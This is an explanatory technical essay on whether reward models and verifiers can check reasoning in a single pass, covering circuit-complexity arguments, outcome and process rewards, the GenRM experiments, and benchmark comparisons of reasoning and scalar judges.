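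A transformer can do this check with the same number of layers however many swaps there are. For each row, it fetches the previous order and the swap, looks up the result in a table of 120 × 10 = 1,200 entries, and records a 1 if the written order differs and a 0 otherwise. Attention then averages these values, giving 0 for the correct trace and 1/8 for the other. With n swaps, a single error gives an average of 1/n, so the precision has to grow with n enough to distinguish 1/n from 0.

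*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes the same check for a transformer's own chain of thought, with the model's next-token prediction as f. The check needs the depth of one pass plus a final gate. Merrill and Sabharwal's proof about logarithmic chains also relies on it. In both proofs, the circuit has to try every possible chain, so the chains must be short. A reward model receives a single chain, so the chain can be polynomially long. Li and colleagues' proof supplies the remaining premise, that a single depth bound covers next-token prediction on all the prefixes.

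Ordinary language models already have this asymmetry. They generate text one token at a time, but a single pass over existing text gives their predictions at every position.

The idea resembles the proof of the Cook–Levin theorem, which states that Boolean satisfiability is NP-complete. The proof represents a machine's entire run as a table, with a row for each step and a column for each tape cell. The content of each table cell depends only on the cell directly above it and that cell's two neighbours. The table therefore records a valid run exactly when every small window is consistent with the machine's rules, the first row matches the input, and the run ends by accepting. A circuit can test all the windows in parallel without majority gates.

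Every problem in P therefore has polynomially long traces that a constant-depth circuit can check. These traces can be large, and a run of 1,000 steps may need a table of a million cells. The chains that simulate Turing machines are shorter, with one token per step, but a checker has to add up the recorded moves to find each head's position, so the natural check needs TC⁰ circuits, which can count.

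### Paths and other certificates

A solution can be checked without a record of the search that found it, even if that search was long and had many dead ends. In an appendix to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), Feng, Zhang and colleagues model a deduction as a path through a directed graph whose vertices are intermediate conclusions and whose edges are valid inferences. A circuit can test in parallel whether each consecutive pair of vertices is an edge, then take the AND of the results. Checking a proposed path is in TC⁰, while deciding whether a path exists is NL-complete.

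This test is too weak when a conclusion needs two premises, as in Horn clauses, because the checker must confirm that both premises appeared earlier in the solution. It can still check every conclusion in parallel, although finding such derivations is P-hard.

Feng and colleagues also claim that path construction lies outside TC¹ unless NL = TC¹. This is wrong because NL is contained in TC¹, as the log-depth algorithm for reachability illustrates. They need a separation between TC⁰ and NL, which is still a conjecture. They conclude that judging whether a response is correct takes little computation, but their theorem supports this only for responses that include the path. If a response says only that a path exists, the checker has to solve the reachability problem itself.

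Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues note in *Let Me Think!* (2025) that no path certifies that two vertices lie in separate components. A list of vertices can do so if it contains the start vertex, omits the target and has no edge leading out of it. Testing every edge in parallel is enough to confirm this. Whether one pass can check a solution therefore also depends on which evidence its writer included.

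### When the parallel check breaks down

When a solution skips steps, the checker has to work them out itself. If a solution to the eight-swap problem gives only the orders after steps 4 and 8, each test has to combine four swaps, which is still manageable. But if a solution for n swaps gives only the halfway order, each test covers n/2 swaps and is about as hard as the original problem. A single pass can still check the solution if the gaps grow like log n, as with groups of swaps in a written chain.

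Checking a step can also require serial work even when the step doesn't appear to skip anything. For example, checking the line "running this program prints 17" may require simulating the whole run. Dividing a solution into numbered lines therefore isn't enough, because the derivation applies only if the rule for every step is in TC⁰.

Checking a step in ordinary prose may require more than the nearby text. A line may rely on an assumption that no longer applies, and a proof by cases may handle each case it lists correctly but leave one out. Attention can reach any earlier token, so distance in the text is a smaller obstacle than the lack of a fixed rule f for valid steps in ordinary prose. Without such a rule, the theorem doesn't apply. Formal proof languages supply one, though a single step may still involve a long computation.

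Finally, a trace can follow a procedure correctly but answer the wrong question. A solution that omits the third swap and applies the other seven correctly passes every row test, because those tests use the solution's own list of swaps. If the question asks where object D ends up, "C is at place 4" doesn't answer it, even though it correctly describes the final order. For swaps, the checker can compare the starting order, each swap and the requested object with the question. For a problem in words, it also has to work out which calculation the question requires, which can be as hard as solving the problem.

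### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model gives one score to a whole solution, and developers usually train it to predict whether the final answer is right. A process reward model scores each step. These names describe the scores and training labels, not the input. An outcome reward model can in principle run the parallel check if it reads the full solution, but not if it reads only the answer.

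A process reward model that scores every step is still limited to TC⁰. With causal attention, a single pass can produce a score at the end of each step, and a constant-depth circuit can find the lowest score. Running a separate pass for each step adds no serial depth if no pass uses another's result, because all the passes could run in parallel.

Step scores help in training. An outcome label gives one bit for the entire solution, so the model has to learn which rows to compare. A step label shows where the error is, but developers have to decide what the label means. In the erroneous trace, only row 5 fails if the label means "follows from the row above", but rows 5 to 8 all fail if it means "matches the true order". One pass can check whether each row follows from the row above. If all the checks up to a row pass, that row also matches the true order. After a failed check, though, a later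 mistake can bring the trace back to the true order, and detecting this can be as hard as checking an answer without its working. If the label instead means "likely to lead to a right answer", the model has to predict what the solver will do next.

Outcome labels can also reward faulty work. Suppose step 6 of the erroneous trace contains a second mistake and gives EBDCA, which is the true order at that point but doesn't follow from the row above. The remaining steps then lead to the right answer, so the outcome label is "correct" even though rows 5 and 6 both fail their tests.

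Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, analysed how this affects a model that learns only from whether its final answers are right. For each possible choice at each step, they define the ratio

ρ = P(right answer | the model makes this choice) / P(right answer | it makes another).

Training reinforces the choice if ρ is above 1 and suppresses it if ρ is below 1. If a correct step leads to a right answer 30 per cent of the time and the alternatives do 10 per cent of the time, ρ is 3. But a weak model may make so many later mistakes that the correct step succeeds less often than a faulty shortcut, and training then favours the shortcut. When correct steps have a large enough advantage, training provably recovers the right sequence in a number of updates that grows with the square of the sequence's length. The analysis assumes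 a simplified model that chooses among fixed skills and trains only on successful attempts.

Ran-Milo and colleagues give a more favourable example. Their task has two separate directed chains of n vertices, and the model has to name the last vertex of the chain that contains a given starting vertex. They prove that a one-layer linear transformer, rewarded only for the final answer, can learn to follow the chain vertex by vertex if enough training examples start near its end. If too few do, learning becomes infeasible as the chains grow. The reward doesn't require the direct route, because a model that moves back and forth along the right chain can also score almost perfectly.

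Even when a solution contains a full trace, a model may read off the answer without checking it. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) proved in *Ceiling of a Task* that once a model has finished its chain of thought, a constant-depth circuit can recover the answer from the chain at least as accurately as the model does. The result covers only reading the answer, which may be wrong if the chain is wrong.

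Experiments by He and colleagues on MATH-500 and AIME problems fit that distinction. Erasing the chain lowered the accuracy of open reasoning models by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling its tokens did as much harm, but shuffling its sentences did none. When the models were given only the beginning of the chain, their accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. These models seem to have found the answer in the text without checking whether each sentence followed from the one before. The experiments tested models that answer questions, so it is still unknown whether reward models take the same shortcut.

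### From one hard input to typical accuracy

A proof that no fixed-depth model solves a problem on every input may still allow a model that is almost always right. Ran-Milo and colleagues' result for the two-chain task shows how large the gap can be. They prove that if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, a fixed-depth transformer with logarithmic precision can't always name the right endpoint in a single step. They then bound its single-step reward, which is the average probability it gives to the right endpoint:

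reward ≤ 1 − 1/((2n)! · 2(n − 1)).

The lemma behind this bound assumes that examples are drawn uniformly from all (2n)!·(n − 1) pairs of graph and starting vertex, and that the model's top-ranked answer is wrong for at least one pair. The right answer for that pair isn't ranked first, so the model gives it a probability of at most ½. The average probability of the right answer is therefore at most 1 − 1/(2·(2n)!·(n − 1)).

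At n = 5 there are 14,515,200 pairs, and the bound is 1 − 1/29,030,400. A model that makes one error in about 29 million attempts would satisfy it. At n = 10, one error in about 4 × 10¹⁹ attempts would be enough. The bound may not apply at n = 5, because the conjecture implies that every fixed depth fails at some lengths, but not which ones. Ran-Milo and colleagues describe the reward as bounded away from 1 by a constant, which is true for a particular n, but the gap shrinks extremely fast as n grows.

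He and colleagues define a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that circuits of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on a stated distribution of inputs. They call a task *inherently serial* if no such family of circuits is right on every input, even if the ceiling approaches 100 per cent. A task is *average-case serial* if the ceiling stays some fixed margin below 100 per cent on all sufficiently long inputs, and *maximally serial* if the ceiling falls to the level of guessing. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove only that their task is inherently serial.

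The A₅ task is maximally serial for random lists, a result that He and colleagues credit to Miles and Viola (2013). It depends on a conjecture such as TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. A simpler argument shows why random lists can't be much easier than the hardest ones. Take any list x₁, …, xₙ, choose random elements r₁, …, rₙ of A₅, and replace the list with

x₁r₁, r₁⁻¹x₂r₂, …, rₙ₋₁⁻¹xₙrₙ.

Each new element is uniformly random and independent of the others. Neighbouring r's cancel, so the new product is the old one times rₙ, and multiplying by rₙ⁻¹ recovers the original answer. If a model is right on 60 per cent of random lists, one can disguise a difficult list in 1,000 ways, run the model on them in parallel and take a majority vote of the recovered answers. The vote is wrong less than once in 100 million times. A fixed-depth model that stayed at 60 per cent on random lists of every length would therefore yield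 constant-depth circuits that work on all lists, which is impossible if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ (in the form that allows a different circuit for each length).

The same limit applies to an answer-only reward model. If it scored the true product highest among the 60 candidates on 60 per cent of random lists, the candidate test and the majority vote together would solve every list.

A similar argument strengthens the bound for the two-chain task. Shuffling the edges and relabelling the vertices at random turns any graph into a random one with the start at the same position in its chain. A model with 60 per cent accuracy at every starting position could solve any graph by majority vote over many such random versions. Where the conjecture rules this out for length n, the model's accuracy must be below 60 per cent for at least one of the n − 1 starting positions, so its average reward is below 1 − 0.4/(n −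 1). If this held for n = 5, the model would make at least one error in ten, compared with one in 29 million under the earlier bound.

Mirtaheri and colleagues study an undirected version in which the model has to decide which of two vertices is connected to the start. Assuming that the complexity class L isn't contained in TC⁰, they prove that a majority vote over polynomially many chains of constant length has a worst-case accuracy of at most ½ + o(1), where o(1) vanishes as the graph grows. They also prove an average-case result for two randomly labelled paths of length L, which needs no conjecture. An algorithm that looks up the neighbours of one vertex at a time does no better than a coin toss with at most (L − 2)/2 lookups, while L − 1 are enough. For paths of length 100, that means 49 and 99 lookups. But a transformer reads all the edges at once, so this result limits transformers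 only if the lookup model describes them fairly.

He and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch to compute random group products on lists of 8 to 128 elements. Models that wrote out the running product solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased it. Models trained without a chain did well on short lists, then dropped to the ceiling as the lists became too long for their depth. This is average-case evidence about a known distribution, but it concerns computing answers, not grading them. The ceiling for MATH-500 and AIME is unknown.

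Evidence about reward models must come from the solutions they actually grade. A useful experiment would give the same reward model correct and incorrect solutions of increasing length, each with and without its intermediate steps, and record how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. The wrong answers should include some that pass simple checks such as parity. False acceptances matter especially in best-of-N selection, because searching through many answers can find the reward model's rare mistakes. If a reward model gives its top score to 1 per cent of incorrect answers, independently, a set of 100 incorrect answers has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such mistake.

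## The GenRM experiment: verifiers that write before they judge

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether reward models judge solutions better when they write out their reasoning first. It compared a scalar reward model, a language model that answers "Yes" or "No" at once, and a language model that writes a rationale before it answers. Only the third takes extra serial steps. The second still makes a single pass, so it helps show whether any gain comes from writing the rationale or just from giving the verdict as text. In slides for a 2025 conference talk, Zhang and colleagues hypothesized that language models "need tokens to think, even for verification".

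### Three ways to score a solution

Let x be a problem and y a proposed solution. The scalar reward model reads both and converts one raw output z into a score between 0 and 1:

r(x, y) = sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training minimises

−log r(x, y⁺) − log(1 − r(x, y⁻)),

averaged over equal numbers of correct solutions y⁺ and incorrect solutions y⁻. For an incorrect solution, a score of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the loss, while a score of 0.999 adds about 6.9.

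The direct version of GenRM, short for "generative reward model", adds the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" to the text. Its score is the probability that the next token is "Yes":

r_direct(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, question).

Training raises the probability of "Yes" after correct solutions and of "No" after incorrect ones. If the model gives no probability to any other token, p(Yes) equals sigmoid(z_Yes − z_No), and the loss is the same as the scalar model's. In that case, the direct verifier is a scalar reward model whose score is the difference between two of the language model's existing logits.

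GenRM-CoT gets the instruction "Let's verify step by step" and writes a rationale v before the question. Its score is

r_CoT(x, y) = p(Yes | x, y, v, question).

The rationales usually go through the solution one step at a time, so longer solutions tend to get longer rationales. If the rationales had bounded length, computing the verdict would remain in TC⁰.

In one example, a man cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 for Netflix. He also buys two other services that normally cost $10 each, with 20 per cent off for the bundle. The proposed solution treats $10 as the price of both services together, so it prices the bundle at $8 instead of $16. The scalar model scored this solution 0.999, while GenRM-CoT recalculated the price and scored it 0.0015.

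### Voting adds width

GenRM-CoT normally samples K = 32 rationales and averages their scores:

r(x, y) = (1/K) · Σₖ p(Yes | x, y, vₖ, question).

If each rationale has 200 tokens, the model writes 6,400 tokens across all 32. No rationale depends on another, so the model can generate them in parallel, and the longest chain of dependent steps is still about 200 tokens. Voting therefore adds parallel computation without adding depth. It doesn't help the direct verifier, because repeating the same pass on the same text gives the same probability. Wording the question 32 different ways could change the average probability, but a constant-depth circuit could still compute that average.

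Voting is useful when rationales contain random mistakes. The majority vote of 31 independent rationales is right about 99 per cent of the time if each rationale is right 70 per cent of the time, but only about 13 per cent of the time if each is right 40 per cent of the time. Voting therefore can't make up for rationales that are too short, or a model that is too weak, to do the check.

### Tasks, models and rationales

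Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers on two list tasks and on GSM8K. They also tested the GSM8K verifiers on 500 high-school competition problems from the MATH dataset, without training them on that dataset.

| Task | Training problems | Solutions for training | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | 350 lists of each length from 2 to 4 | 128 sampled per list; about 50,000 distinct examples | Lists of 6 words |
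| Sorting words alphabetically | 4,096 lists of each length from 2 to 4 | 64 sampled per list; about 100,000 distinct examples | Lists of 5 words |
| GSM8K | About 7,200 | 50 sampled per problem; at most 16 correct and 16 incorrect used | About 1,300 |

On the list tasks, Gemma-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, wrote the solutions and was also the base model for the verifiers. On GSM8K, Google's larger Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the solutions, and the verifiers were Gemma models with 2, 7 and 9 billion parameters.

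A program generated the training rationales for the list tasks, so they contained no mistakes. For the names Jacob and Vivian and the answer "b n", the rationale checks whether the answer has one letter per name, then whether "b" is the last letter of "J a c o b" and "n" is the last letter of "V i v i a n".

For GSM8K, Gemini 1.0 Pro wrote the rationales. Its prompt included a reference solution, another model-written one that had reached the right answer. Zhang and colleagues kept only the rationales whose verdicts matched an automatic check of the answer, and dropped any solution for which half or fewer of the rationales matched. The verifiers didn't see the reference solutions during fine-tuning or testing.

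### What the headline percentages compare

The conference version of *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025) reports accuracy rising from 5 to 45.3 per cent on the list tasks and from 73 to 93.4 per cent on GSM8K. The starting figures are the share of problems the solution generator gets right in one attempt without a verifier, not the scores of the scalar reward model. The end figures use best-of-N with GenRM-CoT.

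| Task | One solution, no verifier | Best-of-N with GenRM-CoT | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| List tasks (average of two) | 5.0% | 45.3% | 32 |
| GSM8K | 73.0% | 93.4% | 16 |
| MATH, with verifiers trained on GSM8K | 28.0% | 44.6% | 32 |

These gains therefore combine the benefits of sampling many solutions, having any verifier at all, and writing a rationale. The GSM8K chart comparing all the verifiers spans roughly 84 to 92 per cent, so much of the 20-point gain doesn't depend on written rationales.

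Across the tasks, the direct verifier did about as well as the scalar model or slightly better, as expected of two single-pass models with almost the same loss. GenRM-CoT did substantially better than the direct verifier. On the list tasks it came close to a perfect verifier, which picks a correct solution whenever the N include one.

GenRM-CoT also needed fewer solutions to match the scalar model. On MATH, it did as well with five solutions as the scalar model did with 32, a 6.4-fold reduction. The charts for the other tasks show smaller reductions, 1.5-fold on the lists and 1.2-fold on GSM8K. None of these figures includes the compute used to write the rationales.

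### Do the gains follow the need for serial work?

Best-of-N with GenRM-CoT raised accuracy by about 40 percentage points on the list tasks and about 20 on GSM8K, where only 27 points were left to gain. As a share of the problems that a single attempt got wrong, the gain was larger on GSM8K, at 76 per cent compared with 42 per cent on the list tasks. Neither measure separates the effect of the rationale from the effect of having more solutions to choose from.

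The list tasks are also less serial than they may seem. Checking a string of last letters takes a separate test for each word. Checking that a list is in order takes one comparison per pair of neighbouring words, and checking that no words are missing only requires counting. A constant-depth circuit can run all these tests in parallel, so both checks are in TC⁰. GenRM-CoT's success on these tasks therefore can't show that written steps let it compute more than a single pass can.

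A small model may still need several steps for such a check. Language models usually receive text in pieces of several letters, so the model has to recall how a name is spelled before it can find the last letter. The rationale spells the name out, so the model can read the letter directly. Writing could plausibly help in this way even if the number of steps doesn't grow beyond constant depth. The program-written rationales may also have helped, because GSM8K had no equally reliable training text. The 45.3 per cent average also combines very different results on the two list tasks. The chart for last letters ends just above 20 per cent, so most of the average must come from word sorting.

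GSM8K solutions are short and show their working, so a single pass could in principle check every step. Many of the mistakes are simple. One solution divides 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units and reports that editing took 12 per cent of the time, when the right answer is 20 per cent. The scalar model scored this solution 0.841, and GenRM-CoT scored it 0.25. A fixed-depth network with suitable weights could detect the error, so the scalar model failed because of what it had learned, not because of the TC⁰ limit.

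The large saving on MATH may reflect generalisation more than extra serial computation. These verifiers had trained only on grade-school problems. Writing a rationale lets a model apply algebra from pretraining to an unfamiliar problem, whereas the scalar model must rely on a score it learned from easier solutions. GenRM-CoT did better at all five difficulty levels of MATH, but harder problems don't necessarily need more serial steps.

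### What the ablations separate

GenRM differs from the scalar baseline in more than its rationales. By default, both the direct verifier and GenRM-CoT also learn to write correct solutions. Their training loss is

L = L_verify + λ · L_solve,

with λ = 1/3 for the list tasks and 1/4 for GSM8K. Setting λ to 0 removes the solution-writing part, and this made both verifiers worse on every task. Too much solution data also reduced accuracy. Joint training may explain some of the advantage over the scalar model, but it can't explain why GenRM-CoT beats the direct verifier, since both have it. The direct verifier also beat the scalar model on GSM8K without joint training, so the text format may help a little by itself.

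The effect of voting is easier to separate from that of writing, because GenRM-CoT can also judge with a single rationale, generated by always picking the most likely token. With the 7-billion-parameter verifier, this solved up to about 89 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 91.7 per cent when the verifier averaged over many rationales. The headline comparison between GenRM-CoT and the direct verifier therefore mixes both effects. Comparing the direct verdict with the verdict after a single rationale isolates the effect of writing.

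The results also depended on the rationales used for training. When Gemini wrote them without reference solutions in its prompt, the same verifier solved 87.8 per cent of problems instead of 91.7. Training on several rationales per solution helped too, perhaps because their mistakes partly cancelled out. Copying Gemini's judgement wouldn't have produced these results, because Gemini did worse than the fine-tuned Gemma verifiers when prompted to judge, even with 32 votes.

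These ablations don't rule out another major explanation, that the gain comes from richer training data. The scalar and direct verifiers learn from one label per solution, whereas GenRM-CoT learns from comments on individual steps, written by a stronger model with access to a correct solution. One test would be to train a verifier on the same rationales but have it give the verdict first, so that the verdict still comes from a single pass. This would work like the *hint* condition in Li and colleagues' experiments.

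Another useful control would replace the rationale with the same number of blank padding tokens, which add no serial steps. None of the ablations includes either control, so they don't separate the effect of added depth from the effects of better training data or extra workspace.

Zhang and colleagues also found that GenRM-CoT sometimes solves the problem again. In one case, it went through a faulty solution to a problem about two people's ages without finding the mistake, then worked out the answer a different way and rejected the solution. This is a legitimate way to verify an answer, and it does take serial computation. But if a verifier is just making another attempt at the problem, using the same compute to generate more solutions might help as much.

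### Verifying or sampling more solutions

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing GenRM-CoT-style verifiers with self-consistency at equal compute. Self-consistency samples many solutions and returns the most common final answer, without a verifier. Arian Hosseini and Hritik Bansal worked on both this study and the original GenRM paper.

Singhi and colleagues count one solution as one unit of compute. If a rationale costs λ units (not the λ in GenRM's training loss), then S solutions with V rationales each cost

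C(S, V) = S · (1 + λV).

They set λ = 2 for their fine-tuned verifiers because each rationale could be up to 2,048 tokens long and each solution up to 1,024. With 32 rationales, generating and checking one solution takes 1 + 2·32 = 65 units of compute. Choosing among 16 solutions then takes 1,040 units, as much as sampling 1,040 solutions for self-consistency. The formula uses these maximum lengths, so it only approximates the number of tokens the models wrote.

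On MATH, GenRM needed fewer solutions than self-consistency but more compute. A fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B verifier with 32 rationales per solution matched self-consistency with a quarter as many solutions. But each solution took 65 units of compute, compared with 1 for self-consistency, so the verifier used about 16 times as much in total. When Singhi and colleagues compared different numbers of solutions and rationales, the verifier needed 8 times the compute to match self-consistency's best result.

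The table gives the compute the verifiers needed, as a multiple of the compute self-consistency used to reach its best result. "Prompted" verifiers were not specially trained for the task.

| Model and test set | Verifier | Compute to match | Improvement, and compute to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | Fine-tuned on MATH | 16× | Almost double at 256× |
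| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | Fine-tuned | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | Prompted | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | Prompted | – | 2.5% at 256× |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | Prompted | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

Self-consistency was better at low compute budgets in every case, and verification was better at high ones. With Llama-3.1-8B on MATH, self-consistency stopped improving at about 128 solutions. The 3.8 per cent improvement therefore took around 16,000 units of compute, close to the amount used by the largest combination tested, 256 solutions with 32 rationales each. Some of the improvements are also too small to be reliable. The GPQA test used only 64 questions, so a 2.5 per cent improvement is fewer than two questions.

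Self-consistency levels off because more samples don't change which answer the generator produces most often. If the right answer appears in 20 per cent of solutions and one wrong answer in 30 per cent, sampling more solutions makes the vote more likely to choose the wrong answer. A good verifier can still pick out the less common right answer. This fits Singhi and colleagues' finding that verification helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative improvement of up to 30 per cent.

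Better verifiers also make verification worthwhile at smaller compute budgets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the prompted one to reach the same accuracy.

For larger budgets, Singhi and colleagues fitted the best number of solutions and rationales to power laws:

S ∝ C^0.57 and V ∝ C^0.39.

With 100 times as much compute, one should therefore sample about 14 times as many solutions and write about six times as many rationales for each. This is mostly a choice between two kinds of width, because neither increase makes a single rationale longer.

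Singhi and colleagues didn't include scalar reward models in these comparisons, so the study doesn't show whether a verifier that writes is better than a scalar one at equal compute. A scalar model needs only one pass over each solution and could score hundreds of solutions with the compute used to generate a few dozen rationales. Both methods they compared use written reasoning, either to find the solution or to check it. The results therefore show when checking is a good use of compute, but they don't measure how much serial steps help a verifier.

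### Later tests of the cost

Verification can take less compute when the number of solutions isn't fixed in advance. In *Calibrated Reasoning* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter verifier first scores two solutions, and the generator writes more only if the verifier rates both as wrong. This method was more accurate than self-consistency when the maximum number of solutions was low and about as accurate when it was high, using as little as a third of the tokens. With a 32-billion-parameter generator on AIME 2025, it reached 77 per cent accuracy with 75 per cent as many tokens as self-consistency.

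The result differs from Singhi and colleagues' partly because sampling can stop after two solutions on easy problems, while their comparison gave every problem the same budget. A fair comparison would also let self-consistency stop early once enough answers agree.

*When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) tests a verifier that checks individual proof steps and either certifies an answer or declines to give one. On average, the verifier read about 72,000 tokens and wrote about 45,000 per problem. One attempt by the solver, Qwen3-14B, read about 800 tokens and wrote about 5,300. Verifying a problem therefore used as many tokens as about eight attempts if one counts only tokens written, or 19 if one also counts tokens read.

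Over three runs, the verifier certified 105 answers, of which 92 (88 per cent) were right. Self-consistency, which accepted an answer only if all eight attempts agreed, was right on 29 of the 35 answers it accepted (83 per cent). With so few problems, a difference of five points could easily be due to chance. Under a different voting rule, self-consistency was right on 38 of 41 (93 per cent), so it's unclear whether the verifier is more accurate, even when the two methods use similar amounts of compute.

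## Reasoning reward models against scalar ones since 2025

The GenRM experiment couldn't separate the effect of writing a rationale from the effect of richer training data. Some newer language models allow a cleaner test, because the same weights can answer directly or after reasoning. In these tests, reasoning makes judges much more accurate on mathematics, code and logic, but usually makes little difference on safety or factual knowledge. Scalar models trained on far more data still match reasoning models on some of the same benchmarks.

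Most of the benchmarks are pairwise. The judge receives a question with two responses and picks the better one, so guessing scores 50 per cent. RewardBench has four categories: Chat, Chat Hard (pairs whose responses are hard to tell apart), Safety, and Reasoning (mathematics and code). RM-Bench also varies the length and formatting of responses to test whether style affects the judge's choice. In JudgeBench, one response in each pair is objectively wrong.

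### The same model with and without thinking

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested three Qwen3 models on RewardBench with thinking mode on and off. Both modes used the same prompt, and the models judged every pair in both orders. The table shows accuracy in per cent without and with thinking, then the compute used with thinking as a multiple of that used without it.

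| Category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 (1.41×) | 86.5 → 93.0 (1.33×) | 95.1 → 96.1 (1.47×) |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 (1.71×) | 46.6 → 60.1 (1.62×) | 60.1 → 78.8 (1.87×) |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 (1.42×) | 71.6 → 71.7 (1.34×) | 84.2 → 87.7 (1.50×) |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 (4.28×) | 65.8 → 86.9 (2.89×) | 77.1 → 96.1 (2.45×) |

Thinking added about 10 points at every model size, averaged over the four categories. Jayarao and colleagues put the overhead at under 2×, which holds for the two larger models' averages but not for the smallest model's average or for any model in the Reasoning category. In their results, the gap between the modes is larger in Reasoning than in Chat Hard for all three models, although they say Chat Hard consistently shows the largest gap.

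Some of the alternatives they tried used the extra compute in parallel. Combining three verdicts from the 4B model without thinking took 3× the compute and raised its Reasoning score by 0.7 points. Putting seven worked examples in the prompt took 8.74× and raised it by 2.1 points. Thinking used less compute than either and added 19 points, so the gain doesn't come from compute alone. Giving the judge a reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, to compare the responses with raised the score by 8.6 points, nearly half the gain from thinking.

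In Safety, a written rubric defining a proper refusal helped most. It raised the 4B model's score to 95.3 per cent, compared with 87.7 per cent for thinking. Reasoning helped less because judging safety depends on knowing the policy, and a model can't work out a policy it doesn't know by reasoning.

Thinking also made verdicts more stable. When the two responses swapped places, the 4B model changed its choice in about 24 per cent of Reasoning pairs without thinking and about 4 per cent with it. Many of the verdicts without thinking were therefore close to guesses, decided by the order of the responses.

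Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern in Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Relative to the extra computation, reasoning improved judgments most in mathematics and coding. Judgments about safety and knowledge improved little and sometimes got worse. In the cases they examined, reasoning made judgments worse when the judge brought in considerations irrelevant to the question. Larger models had less to gain because they already judged better without reasoning.

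### Training a judge on its verdicts

The Qwen3 models in these two studies had learned to reason by solving problems, not by judging. Developers of reasoning reward models usually add reinforcement learning on preference data, in which the model writes its reasoning and a verdict and receives a reward if the verdict matches the label.

*Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a branch-and-rethink model that judges responses in two turns. In the first, it picks a few criteria from a list of nine, such as factual accuracy or safety, and notes possible problems in each response. In the second, it rereads the responses with those problems in mind and names the better one. Jiao and colleagues designed this to prevent what they call judgment diffusion, in which a judge comments briefly on many criteria and examines none of them closely.

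Training uses GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same task. Leaving aside a large penalty for breaking the format, an attempt scores 0 if its verdict is right and −10 if it is wrong. The algorithm then computes

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose the model judges one pair eight times and is right six times. The mean reward is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 4.33, so each right attempt has an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training makes every token of the six right attempts more likely and every token of the two wrong ones less likely. If all eight verdicts are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

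Jiao and colleagues tried two more detailed rewards, one that scored the strength of the preference on a scale from −3 to 3 and one that rewarded the first turn separately. Both did worse than the simple right-or-wrong reward. Removing the second turn lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score on RMB, another preference benchmark, by 3.7 points.

### Branch-and-rethink and a 70-billion-parameter scalar model

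The strongest scalar model in Jiao and colleagues' comparison was the 70-billion-parameter INF-ORM. Accuracy is in per cent, and times are for one judgement on two H100 chips.

| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | Seconds per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM 70B (scalar) | 95.1 | 70.9 | 70.5 | 0.25 |
| Branch-and-rethink 8B | 91.0 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 9.5 |
| Branch-and-rethink 14B | 92.1 | 85.9 | 74.7 | 15.9 |

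The 14B model scored 15 points higher on RM-Bench with a fifth of the parameters, but it took about 64 times as long and scored lower on RewardBench.

According to the category scores in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the 14B branch-and-rethink model led the scalar model, INF-ORM, on RM-Bench by 27 points in mathematics, 23 in code and 11 in chat, and trailed it by one point in safety. INF-ORM's lead on RewardBench came mostly from the Chat Hard and Safety categories. In RewardBench's Reasoning category, branch-and-rethink scored 98.8 per cent and INF-ORM 99.1.

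One scalar model scores 99.1 per cent on mathematics and code in RewardBench but only 65.6 on mathematics and 56.8 on code in RM-Bench. Wu and colleagues mention a flaw in RewardBench that may explain part of this gap. In its mathematics problems, the preferred response often puts the final result in a box, while the rejected one puts it under an "Answer" heading. A scalar model can learn to recognise the box in a single pass without checking any mathematics, so RewardBench scores in this category are weak evidence that it can check solutions.

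### Scalar models with more training data

Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of scalar models trained on about 20 million preference annotations, is the strongest evidence that a reward model can judge well without writing out its reasoning. The table uses Wu and colleagues' scores to compare two of these models with versions of their own judge, which they trained from the same Qwen3 models on 20,000 examples.

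| Model | How it judges | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | Scalar | 93.4 | 81.6 | 69.3 |
| Fast-slow 4B | One token | 85.9 | 77.7 | 67.0 |
| Fast-slow 4B | Reasoning | 90.5 | 84.6 | 69.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |
| Fast-slow 8B | One token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Fast-slow 8B | Reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |

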